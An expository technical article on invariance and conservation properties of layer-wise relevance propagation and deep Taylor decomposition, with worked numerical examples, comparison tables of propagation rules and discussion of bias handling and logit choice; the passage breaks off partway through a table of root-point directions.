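# Invariance properties of layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor decomposition

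## How relevance propagation divides a prediction among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from a number the network has computed, such as its score for "cat" on one photograph, and works backward through the layers until every pixel has a share of that number. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), and researchers have since applied it to text and scientific data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), for instance, recommends it for checking which variables a network relies on when it models a chaotic system.

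The result is an attribution, a score for each input feature that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to one output. This is easy for a linear model, whose output is a sum of terms w_i x_i, because the contribution of feature i is its own term. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments, where the capital after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Investing $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second yields a total of $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. The derivatives rank the second investment higher, because one more dollar there would return $10, compared with $1.05 in the first. Both rankings are correct, but LRP aims for the one based on where the total came from.

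A deep network's output can't be split into such a list of terms, because the network mixes the inputs through many nonlinear steps. LRP instead divides the output one layer at a time, since the computation within a layer is still mostly a weighted sum. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) presents deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), a framework that justifies several of the same divisions. DTD expands each neuron's relevance around a root point, a setting of the neuron's inputs at which that relevance is zero.

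### One layer at a time

LRP takes its simplest form in a network of ReLU layers. Each neuron k in such a layer multiplies the activations a_j of the neurons below by weights w_jk, adds up the products and a bias b_k, and replaces a negative total by zero:

z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k,  a_k = ReLU(z_k) = max(0, z_k)

The product z_jk = a_j w_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, and it can be positive or negative. In the lowest layer, the activations a_j are the input features.

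LRP passes a quantity called relevance backward through the network. In the output layer, the neuron being explained starts with a relevance equal to its output, and every other neuron starts with zero. In a classifier, the explained output is usually a logit, the raw score for one class before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To see which inputs supported a different class, a user can start from that class's logit instead.

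A propagation rule then divides the relevance R_k of each neuron among the neurons that feed it. The relevance of each of those neurons is the sum of the shares it receives. Bach and colleagues required that the shares of R_k sum to R_k. They defined LRP by constraints of this kind rather than by one algorithm, so many rules count as LRP.

The simplest one, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

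R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) · R_k

The denominator z_k includes the bias, so the share of relevance assigned to the bias does not reach the inputs (other treatments of the bias exist). If a contribution and z_k have opposite signs, the contribution receives relevance opposite in sign to the relevance being divided. A neuron that the ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance and passes none down.

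### A backward pass by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show the procedure:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  y = ReLU(h1 − h2)

At the input x = (2, 1), the hidden activations are h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, and the output is y = 2. LRP therefore divides 2 units of relevance among the inputs.

h1 contributes 3 to y and h2 contributes −1, for a total of 2. LRP-0 assigns h1 a relevance of (3/2)·2 = 3 and h2 a relevance of (−1/2)·2 = −1.

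h1 receives contributions of 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. h2 receives contributions of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, which sum to 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into (2/1)·(−1) = −2 for x1 and (−1/1)·(−1) = 1 for x2.

Adding up, x1 ends with 2 − 2 = 0 and x2 with 1 + 1 = 2. The attribution is (0, 2).

The function itself depends only on x2 when x1 > x2 > 0. Both hidden neurons are then active and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, so small changes to x1 leave the output at 2. When x2 > x1 > 0, the neuron h2 is inactive and y = x1 + x2, so x1 counts as much as x2.

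### Why there are other rules

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, advise against using LRP-0 through a whole deep network because it closely follows the network's gradient, which becomes noisy with depth. They recommend it only for simple functions such as the topmost layers. Some of this noise appears even in the small example, where LRP-0 gives (0, 2) at (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1) at (0.99, 1), although the output moves only from 2 to 1.99. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured the effect on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5%, against 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested.

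The division itself causes trouble too. If large positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, z_k is close to zero and the shares can become arbitrarily large. Bach and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small positive number ε, the stabilizer, to the size of the denominator. This is LRP-ε:

R_j = Σ_k z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

The stabilizer absorbs some relevance, proportionally more where the contributions are weak or contradictory, so the heatmap becomes sparser. Samek, Arras and colleagues used ε = 0.001 in the recurrent part of a network that answers questions about images. An exaggerated ε = 1 makes the effect visible in the two-layer example. The inputs receive (1/3, 5/6), a total of 7/6, and the stabilizer absorbs the other 5/6.

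The αβ rule, also from Bach and colleagues, avoids the cancellation without a stabilizer. It puts the positive contributions to a neuron in one pool and the negative ones in another, and divides relevance within each pool:

R_j = Σ_k (α · z_jk⁺ / Σ_i z_ik⁺ − β · z_jk⁻ / Σ_i z_ik⁻) · R_k,  with α − β = 1

Here z⁺ means max(0, z) and z⁻ means min(0, z), and any bias is included in the sum that matches its sign. The 2015 paper uses α + β = 1, which is the same rule with the sign of β reversed. The two parameters control how strongly supporting and contradicting evidence appear in the heatmap. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, favour α = 2 and β = 1, which in their experience gives sharp heatmaps that still show evidence against the class.

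With those values, h1 receives 4 and h2 receives −2. Because h1 has no negative contributions, its second pool is empty and the formula would divide zero by zero. In such cases, Gibaru and Nyiri send all the relevance through the nonempty pool, which gives 8/3 to x1 and 4/3 to x2. The inputs x1 and x2 receive −4 and 2 from h2. The attribution is (−4/3, 10/3), so x1 now appears as evidence against the output.

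Gibaru and Nyiri prove that LRP-0 is the αβ rule with an α that varies from neuron to neuron. For each neuron, α is the sum of the positive contributions divided by the sum of all its contributions. At y, α is 3/2 and β is 1/2. α grows without limit as the positive and negative contributions approach cancellation, and the αβ rule stays stable because it fixes α in advance.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative contributions altogether. When the activations below are never negative, as after a ReLU, this is the z+ rule:

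R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk⁺ / Σ_i a_i w_ik⁺) · R_k

The z+ rule is designed to produce a heatmap with no negative scores, and it has no parameter to tune. Deep Taylor decomposition leads to the same formula. In the example, h2 contributes negatively, so all the relevance of y goes to h1. The rule then divides h1's 2 units between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives the attribution (4/3, 2/3). The z+ attribution also changes little where the LRP-0 attribution jumped. It is about (1.005, 0.995) at the input (1.01, 1), and (0.99, 1) at the input (0.99, 1).

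Between LRP-0 and the z+ rule lies the γ rule of Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It favours positive weights without discarding the negative ones:

R_j = Σ_k a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) · R_k

A bias enters the denominator as a weight on a constant activation of 1. With γ = 0 the formula is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. With γ = 1 the relevances in the example are (16/15, 14/15), roughly half of the total each.

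| Rule | Relevance of h1, h2 | Relevance of x1, x2 | Sum over inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | 3, −1 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2, −2/3 | 1/3, 5/6 | 7/6 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 4, −2 | −4/3, 10/3 | 2 |
| γ, γ = 1 | 12/5, −2/5 | 16/15, 14/15 | 2 |
| z+ | 2, 0 | 4/3, 2/3 | 2 |

People often use different rules in different layers of one network. For image classifiers, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output, and the γ rule or the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below, where the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate. The αβ and γ rules assume non-negative inputs, so the first layer often needs a different rule, such as the w² or zB rule from DTD. A full specification of an LRP explanation therefore includes the rule used in each layer.

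### Two gradient methods, and why LRP-0 is one of them

Two other attribution methods serve as standard points of comparison. Gradient×input multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In the example the derivatives at (2, 1) are 0 and 2, so gradient×input gives (0, 2).

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a reference point x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features (for images, often a black picture). The method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

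(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

These attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). With the origin as reference point, the line to (2, 1) lies in the region where y = 2·x2, and the result is again (0, 2). With (0, 1) as reference point, only x1 changes along the line. The output rises at the same rate as x1 for the first half and stays flat for the second, so the attribution is (1, 0). The choice of reference point can reverse the ranking of the inputs.

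That LRP-0 and gradient×input both gave (0, 2) is no coincidence. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that the two are the same method on a network with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, provided the denominators include the biases. The argument goes by induction from the top. The claim is that at every layer

R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j

It holds for the output neuron, whose relevance is its own value and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it holds for the neurons k of some layer. Putting R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k into the LRP-0 rule gives, for the layer below,

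R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · a_k · ∂f/∂a_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · ∂f/∂a_k

The ratio a_k / z_k is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is not, so it equals the ReLU's derivative. By the chain rule, the sum on the right is therefore ∂f/∂a_j, and the claim holds one layer further down. At the inputs, this gives R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

Shrikumar and colleagues derive this by multiplying out consecutive layers, where each hidden activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels. This leaves a sum over paths, in which each path contributes the input times the weights along it. In the example, x1 contributes 2·1·1 = 2 through h1 and 2·1·(−1) = −2 through h2, while x2 contributes 1·1·1 = 1 through h1 and 1·(−1)·(−1) = 1 through h2. These are the four shares from the backward pass above.

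When a neuron has a nonzero bias, LRP-0 matches gradient×input only if the denominator includes the bias. For example, the neuron ReLU(x + 1) outputs 2 at x = 1, and gradient×input gives x a score of 1. LRP-0 gives (1/2)·2 = 1 with the bias in the denominator and (1/1)·2 = 2 without it. A non-negligible stabilizer also breaks the equality.

Using a different activation function also breaks the equivalence with gradient×input. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP-ε with a negligible ε always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a nonlinearity's output to its input replaces its derivative. A sigmoid outputs one half when its input is zero, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. In their experiments, LRP-ε failed to give meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid activations. Gibaru and Nyiri also found that LRP-0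 no longer equals gradient×input on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier whose hidden values can be positive or negative.

Where the equivalence holds, LRP-0 has the same flaws as gradient×input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient×input assigns the input zero, while integrated gradients from x′ = 0 assigns it 1. LRP-0 with biases in the denominators also assigns the input zero, because the hidden neuron is off and the whole output goes to the bias, although Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that avoid this problem. The z+ and αβ rules differ from gradient×input even on ReLU networks, as the table shows.

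### Properties one can ask for

The five attributions in the table explain the same output of the same network, and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one. Disagreement on this scale is common among attribution methods generally. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Experiments can help, for example by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and watching the output fall. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such tests cannot easily separate a bad attribution from a misbehaving network, or from the strangeness of a picture with holes in it. They turned to formal properties for that reason. Four such properties bear on LRP and DTD:

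- Conservation, or completeness: the relevances of each layer, and finally of the inputs, sum to the explained output.
- Input shift invariance: the attribution stays the same when someone adds a constant to all inputs and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it.
- Implementation invariance: functionally equivalent networks, which give the same output for every input however their layers are built, receive identical attributions.
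- Sensitivity to the network's own parameters: the attribution changes when the weights that produce the explained output change, including those of the last layers, which distinguish one class from another.

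## Conservation: whether the shares add up to the output

Bach and colleagues made conservation part of the definition of LRP. Conservation matters most when people use a network's output as a quantity and not just to pick a label. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. If the premium is $900, a customer who asks for a breakdown will expect the items to total $900. Ancona and colleagues list completeness, summation to delta and, in cooperative game theory, efficiency as other names for the same property.

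LRP distributes f(x) among the inputs, while integrated gradients distributes f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from a reference point x′. The two totals are equal if f(x′) is zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that most deep networks have a reference point where the output is close to zero.

### From one neuron to the whole network

Write R_{j←k} for the share of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j in the layer below. LRP adds up the shares that each neuron receives:

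R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}

Suppose the propagation rule conserves relevance at every single neuron, so that the shares of R_k add up to R_k:

Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k

The total relevance of the lower layer is then

Σ_j R_j = Σ_j Σ_k R_{j←k} = Σ_k Σ_j R_{j←k} = Σ_k R_k

The first step uses the definition of R_j, the second changes the order of summation, and the third uses conservation at each neuron. Neighbouring layers therefore have the same total relevance. Since this total is f(x) at the output layer, repeating the argument down to the inputs gives Σ_i R_i = f(x).

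*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares the conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's first law, which states that the electric current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. Relevance scores, like currents, can be positive or negative, so conservation does not limit the size of any single score. For example, scores of 1,000 and −998 sum to 2, as do scores of 1 and 1.

A layer's total relevance can also be conserved without conservation at each neuron, because a loss at one neuron could offset a gain at another. But the usual rules don't ensure that losses and gains cancel, so in practice one looks for violations of conservation at individual neurons.

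### Where the bias goes

The proof assumes that all of a neuron's relevance goes to the neurons below it. A bias also affects the output, but it is not one of those neurons. For example, a network with the single neuron ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 2 at x = (1, 1). The inputs contribute 2 and 1, and the bias contributes −1.

With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 gives x1 a relevance of (2/2)·2 = 2 and x2 a relevance of (1/2)·2 = 1. The bias share is (−1/2)·2 = −1. All three add up to 2, but the inputs alone add up to 3, which is more than the network's output. Bach and colleagues give the general formula for what reaches the layer below:

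Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k · (1 − b_k / z_k)

In the example, this is 2·(1 + 1/2) = 3. At an active neuron with positive relevance, a positive bias absorbs some of the relevance and a negative bias adds to it.

If the denominator leaves out the bias, LRP-0 divides by 3 instead of 2, and the inputs receive 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to exactly 2. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions with the origin as reference point. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the neuron is off for the first third and has derivatives 2 and 1 for the rest, so the inputs again receive 4/3 and 2/3. The same match holds for any single ReLU neuron whose bias is zero or negative.

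This second treatment conserves relevance, but it can get the signs wrong. For example, ReLU(x1 − 2x2 + 3) also outputs 2 at (1, 1). The inputs contribute 1 and −2, which sum to −1. Dividing each contribution by this sum and multiplying by the output gives x1 a relevance of −2 and x2 a relevance of 4. These add up to 2, but both signs are wrong, because x1 raised the output and x2 lowered it. With the bias counted, the scores are 1 and −2, and the bias share is 3. If the weight of x2 were −1 instead of −2, the two contributions would cancel and the rule would divide by zero even though the neuron is active.

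Bach and colleagues also mention spreading the bias share over the inputs. In the first example, each input receives half of the −1, which gives 3/2 and 1/2. This conserves relevance and avoids the sign reversal, since each input keeps its own contribution plus a fixed amount. But it assigns relevance to inputs that contributed nothing, such as pixels with value zero.

Whether a rule conserves relevance therefore depends partly on how the biases are counted. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) treats the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, so all relevance ends at either an input or a bias. Gibaru and Nyiri also counted the relevance assigned to biases in VGG-16 and found that their rules conserved the output up to rounding error. The rules differed in how much of the output they assigned to the biases, and the heatmap does not show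 that part.

### Networks without biases

In a network without biases, LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly, provided no denominator is zero. This also follows from calculus, because LRP-0 equals gradient×input on ReLU networks.

Multiply the input of a bias-free ReLU layer by a positive number t. The weighted sums grow by the factor t, and so do the activations, because ReLU(t·z) = t·ReLU(z). The next layer does the same, and so on up to the output:

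f(t·x) = t · f(x)

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree one. Euler's theorem comes from differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1:

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient×input scores. The equation holds except at inputs where the function has no derivative, which happens when a neuron is exactly at its switching point.

A small extension shows what the biases do. If someone multiplies the input and every bias in the network by t, the output again grows by the factor t. Treating the biases as additional variables, Euler's theorem gives

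f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k

The second sum runs over all neurons in all layers and equals the relevance that LRP-0 assigns to the biases when it includes them. In the one-neuron example, the two sums are 3 and −1.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, used homogeneity to show that gradient×input equals integrated gradients in a bias-free network when the reference point is the origin. The gradient of such a network is the same at every point on the line from the origin to x, so averaging it along the line gives the gradient at x. One backward pass therefore replaces the 20 to 300 gradient evaluations that integrated gradients usually takes. Their proof also covers leaky ReLU activations, max pooling, average pooling and skip connections.

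They then trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and a variant of ResNet-50 to classify ImageNet images, each with and without biases. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones) by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The average difference between gradient×input and integrated gradients was 79% to 98% in the networks with biases and at most 1.2% in those without. So at least for these classifiers, the biases accounted for most of the disagreement between the two methods.

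Bias-free networks have drawbacks. They always output zero for an all-zero input, which may not suit the task, and features with values near zero tend to get low scores because the reference point is fixed at zero. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking case by case whether a network can do without biases.

### Stabilizers and empty pools

LRP-ε loses relevance even in a bias-free network. A neuron with a positive sum z_k passes on only the fraction z_k / (z_k + ε) of its relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses a fairly large ε of 0.1 in every layer, despite this loss, to get a smoother attribution. With this ε, a neuron with z_k = 10 passes on 99% of its relevance, and one with z_k = 0.1 passes on half. The missing relevance comes mostly from weakly active neurons, so rescaling the finished attribution to the right total does not restore their share.

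A stabilizer can also increase the total. In the two-layer example with ε = 1, it absorbs half of neuron h2's negative relevance, which raises the total by 1/3.

The αβ rule can break conservation in a different way. Bach and colleagues introduced it as a stabilizing method "that does not leak relevance", although their formula for the sum still contains bias terms. Without biases, the positive contributions to a neuron share α·R_k and the negative ones share −β·R_k, which add up to R_k because α − β = 1. This requires the neuron to have both positive and negative contributions. If it has no negative ones, nothing receives the −β·R_k, and the inputs together get α·R_k instead of R_k.

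Suppose the neuron is ReLU(2x1 + x2), again at (1, 1), with output 3. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2, which add up to twice the output. If every active neuron in ten successive layers had only positive contributions, the total would grow by a factor of 1,024. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a common implementation that adds ε to the denominator of each pool. The empty negative pool then yields zero instead of an undefined 0/0, so the total doubles without an error to alert the user. Sending all the relevance through the nonempty pool, as in the two-layer example, restores conservation.

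When the bias of −1 is added back, it is the only negative contribution and receives a share of −2. The shares then add up to the output of 2, but the inputs still receive 8/3 and 4/3, which together are twice the output. The table shows how each rule divides the output of ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1).

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Bias share | Sum over inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0, bias counted | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
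| LRP-0, bias left out | 4/3 | 2/3 | none | 2 |
| LRP-0, bias spread evenly | 3/2 | 1/2 | none | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1, bias counted | 1.90 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 2.86 |
| γ, γ = 1, bias counted | 8/5 | 4/5 | −2/5 | 12/5 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1, bias counted | 8/3 | 4/3 | −2 | 4 |
| z+ | 4/3 | 2/3 | none | 2 |

In the LRP-ε row, the stabilizer absorbs the remaining 0.10. In every row, x1's share is at least twice x2's, so for this neuron the choice of rule affects the total more than the ranking.

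Some violations of conservation are harmless. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out that an αβ rule with β ≠ α − 1 still multiplies the relevance of every neuron in a layer by the same constant. With α = 2 and β = 0, for example, each layer doubles the total, and dividing by two at each layer corrects it. An empty pool, where a neuron has no contributions of one sign, is worse because the factor then varies from neuron to neuron. With α = 2 and β = 1, if two neurons each have a relevance of 1 and only one lacks negative contributions, its inputs receive a total of 2 and the other neuron's inputs receive 1, so no common factor can correct both.

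*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), an earlier paper by Nyiri and Gibaru, states that only the γ and αβ rules can guarantee conservation between layers. This seems to overstate how well both rules conserve relevance, given the leaks described above, and to overlook LRP-0, which conserves it exactly in a bias-free network. Their own method conserves relevance only up to a multiplicative factor, which lets them avoid dividing by small numbers.

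The z+ rule conserves relevance when neurons are bias-free ReLUs with non-negative inputs, because every active neuron then has at least one positive contribution. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the rule loses part of the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where a neuron can have a nonzero value without any positive contributions, so its relevance can't be passed to any input. Attention and normalization layers in transformers break conservation for other reasons.

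### Positive and consistent attributions

Montavon and colleagues combine conservation with a condition on signs. They consider a function f whose output is never negative and measures how much of some object an image contains, with f(x) = 0 meaning that the object is absent. They then define three terms:

- An attribution is conservative if its scores sum to f(x) for every input x.
- It is positive if no score is ever below zero.
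- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

Consistency is useful because it requires every score to be zero when f(x) = 0, whereas a merely conservative attribution could assign positive and negative scores that cancel. But consistency assumes that no pixel counts as evidence against the object. Ancona and colleagues report that this assumption did not hold for the tasks they studied.

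An attribution can easily be consistent without explaining anything. Montavon and colleagues give two examples, one that divides f(x) equally among all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. Neither depends on what the network does with the individual pixels.

Bach and colleagues give a less artificial example, which divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the linear function 3x1 − x2 at (1, 1), this gives 3/2 and 1/2. They presented it as a warning that conservation alone does not guarantee a meaningful result, since every input is counted as supporting the prediction. Yet the attribution satisfies the later definition of consistency wherever the function's output is positive or zero, while the obvious attribution for this function, 3 and −1, fails it because one share is negative. On that evidence, I would hesitate to call positivity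 a mark of correctness. It is better suited to networks that detect the presence of something than to networks that combine evidence for and against a prediction.

Conservation supplies only one equation, while an attribution has one unknown per input. In the two-layer example, the LRP-0 and z+ attributions both sum to 2 but rank the inputs in opposite orders. Bach and colleagues suggest narrowing the choice with an ordering constraint. At a neuron with positive relevance and a positive total, a larger positive contribution should never receive a smaller share. This rules out giving all the relevance to an arbitrary first input but still allows an equal split. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can list in advance all the properties a meaningful attribution needs, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest.

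### Which total to divide

The sum of the shares also depends on the relevance value that starts the backward pass, which is partly a convention. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) notes that users start from either the network's output, f(x), or 1. Because the standard rules are linear in relevance, starting from 1 instead of f(x) divides every score by f(x), so the scores sum to 1 however confident the prediction is.

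Even the logit, the usual starting point, is partly arbitrary. If a classifier has logits of 3 and 1 for its two classes, softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 10 to both logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But LRP now has a total relevance of 13 to distribute for the first class instead of 3.

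The treatment of the bias determines where the extra 10 units go. Suppose the output neuron had no bias before and the 10 is added as its bias. If LRP-0 counts the bias, the bias receives 10 and the input scores stay the same. If LRP-0 leaves the bias out, every input score is multiplied by 13/3. The ranking of the inputs doesn't change in either case.

The ranking can change if the added amount depends on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding any function g(x) to all the logits leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

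The problem arises even with two linear logits, 3·x1 and x1, which equal 3 and 1 at the input (1, 1). Adding 10·x2 to both gives 13 and 11. LRP-0 now assigns x2 a relevance of 10 out of 13 for the first class, although x2 doesn't affect the probabilities at any input. The relevances add up to the logit and describe it correctly, but a user who wanted to know why the classifier preferred the first class would wrongly conclude that x2 was the main reason.

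*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carries this out on VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier. The alteration makes all logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer, without changing any probability. This strongly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities. The experiments used gradient-based methods, but the paper argues that the point extends to LRP. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) observes that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients, so the problem may arise without deliberate tampering.

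Ordinary networks still tend to produce sensible-looking logit heatmaps, even though the training loss does not prevent a stray g. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a trained classifier's logits also act as a rough model of how likely each image is for its class. In their experiments on small images, strengthening this model made the gradients more informative, and weakening it made them less so. If they are right, a logit heatmap partly reflects what images of the class look like, as well as how the network tells the classes apart.

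Switching to probabilities removes the arbitrary term, but it isn't a clear improvement in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared probabilities with logits and found that the better choice depends on the method. Integrated gradients and related methods did better on logits, and results for simpler gradient methods fluctuated.

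With two classes, the difference between the logits is another candidate. Any term common to both logits cancels, so in the linear example the difference is 2·x1 before and after the change, and x1 receives the whole total of 2. A difference of zero also means that both classes are equally probable, which a single logit of zero does not. The difference therefore fits the original setting of Bach and colleagues, who assumed a classifier with its decision threshold at zero and wanted each score to measure a contribution relative to maximal uncertainty.

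In one experiment, Montavon and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by training a small network on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 if neither was. The total to be explained was therefore roughly the same for every image that contained a target digit. The pixel scores from their DTD rules summed to the output, whereas the scores from a single Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby root point left a large fraction of it unaccounted for.

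## Deep Taylor decomposition and its root points

The first LRP rules were proposals, judged by whether they conserved relevance and by how their heatmaps looked. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive such rules from the function the network computes. They used the Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes at that point.

### Expanding the whole network

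For a network output f, an input x and some other point x̃, the expansion is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + ε

where ε collects the second-order and higher terms. If x̃ is a root point, f(x̃) is zero and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one input. Montavon and colleagues imagine a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − x̃ is then zero outside the building, so only the building's pixels receive relevance.

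The nearest root changes the image least, and for a smooth function it also gives scores that are never negative. But finding it takes a slow search that may fail. A deep network's output can also drop to zero after a change too small to see, and a person can't learn anything from such a root. Some of the output also goes unattributed, because most higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion involve several pixels at once and can't be assigned to any single pixel.

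A bias-free ReLU network needs no search for a root point. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, choose a root point very close to the origin, on the line from the origin to x. The network is linear along this line, so the higher-order terms vanish and the relevances equal gradient×input. These relevances have the noise problem described earlier, which DTD was meant to avoid.

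### Expanding one neuron

DTD replaces the single expansion of the network by a separate expansion for each neuron. The simplest case is a network with one layer of ReLU neurons whose activations are added up to give the output:

x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j),  f = Σ_j x_j

The output's relevance is f itself. Activations can't be negative, so the sum is zero only when all of them are zero, and this is the root point. The derivative with respect to each x_j is 1, which gives R_j = x_j. The relevance of neuron j is therefore a known function of the inputs:

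R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

Suppose the neuron is active, and write z_j for the sum inside the maximum. To find a root, DTD starts at the input and moves along a direction v until the sum reaches zero:

x̃_i = x_i − t·v_i,  z_j − t · Σ_i w_ij v_i = 0,  so t = z_j / Σ_i w_ij v_i

The derivative of R_j with respect to x_i is w_ij, so the first-order term for input i is w_ij (x_i − x̃_i) = w_ij · t · v_i. Substituting t, and using R_j = z_j, gives the share of input i. Adding up over all neurons gives the general DTD rule:

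R_i = Σ_j (w_ij v_i / Σ_i' w_i'j v_i') · R_j

The direction vector can differ from neuron to neuron, but its length cancels. The shares of each R_j add up to R_j for any bias, because the bias appears only in the position of the root point.

The root lies where the neuron switches off and the ReLU has no derivative. Samek and colleagues therefore choose an expansion point just before it, where the neuron's output is a vanishingly small positive number. The workshop paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* uses the term "active set" for the region where the neuron is on. The neuron is linear there, so the first-order expansion is exact.

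### Which way to move

Almost any direction leads to a root. Montavon and colleagues chose directions according to the values the inputs can take, so that the root would be a possible input.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root is available. The shortest way to it follows the weights, v_i = w_ij, and the general rule becomes the w² rule:

R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_i' w_i'j²) · R_j

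If the inputs are never negative, as after a ReLU, the nearest root may lie outside the allowed range. DTD then moves toward the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and the others keep their values, so v_i = x_i for positive weights and v_i = 0 otherwise. This gives the z+ rule.

Pixels usually have a lowest value l_i ≤ 0 and a highest value h_i ≥ 0. DTD moves toward the image that suits the neuron least, with l_i wherever the weight is positive and h_i wherever it is negative. The result is the zB rule, named after the box of allowed values:

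R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / (Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j − l_i' w_i'j⁺ − h_i' w_i'j⁻) · R_j

Moving straight toward the origin (v_i = x_i) gives LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator. The table applies all four directions to the neuron ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1) at the input (2, 1), where its output is 2. The zB rule uses a pixel range of 0 to 3.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Relevance of x1, x2 |
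| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | (2, −1) | (6/5, 7/5) | 8/5, 2/5 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | 8/3, −2/3 |
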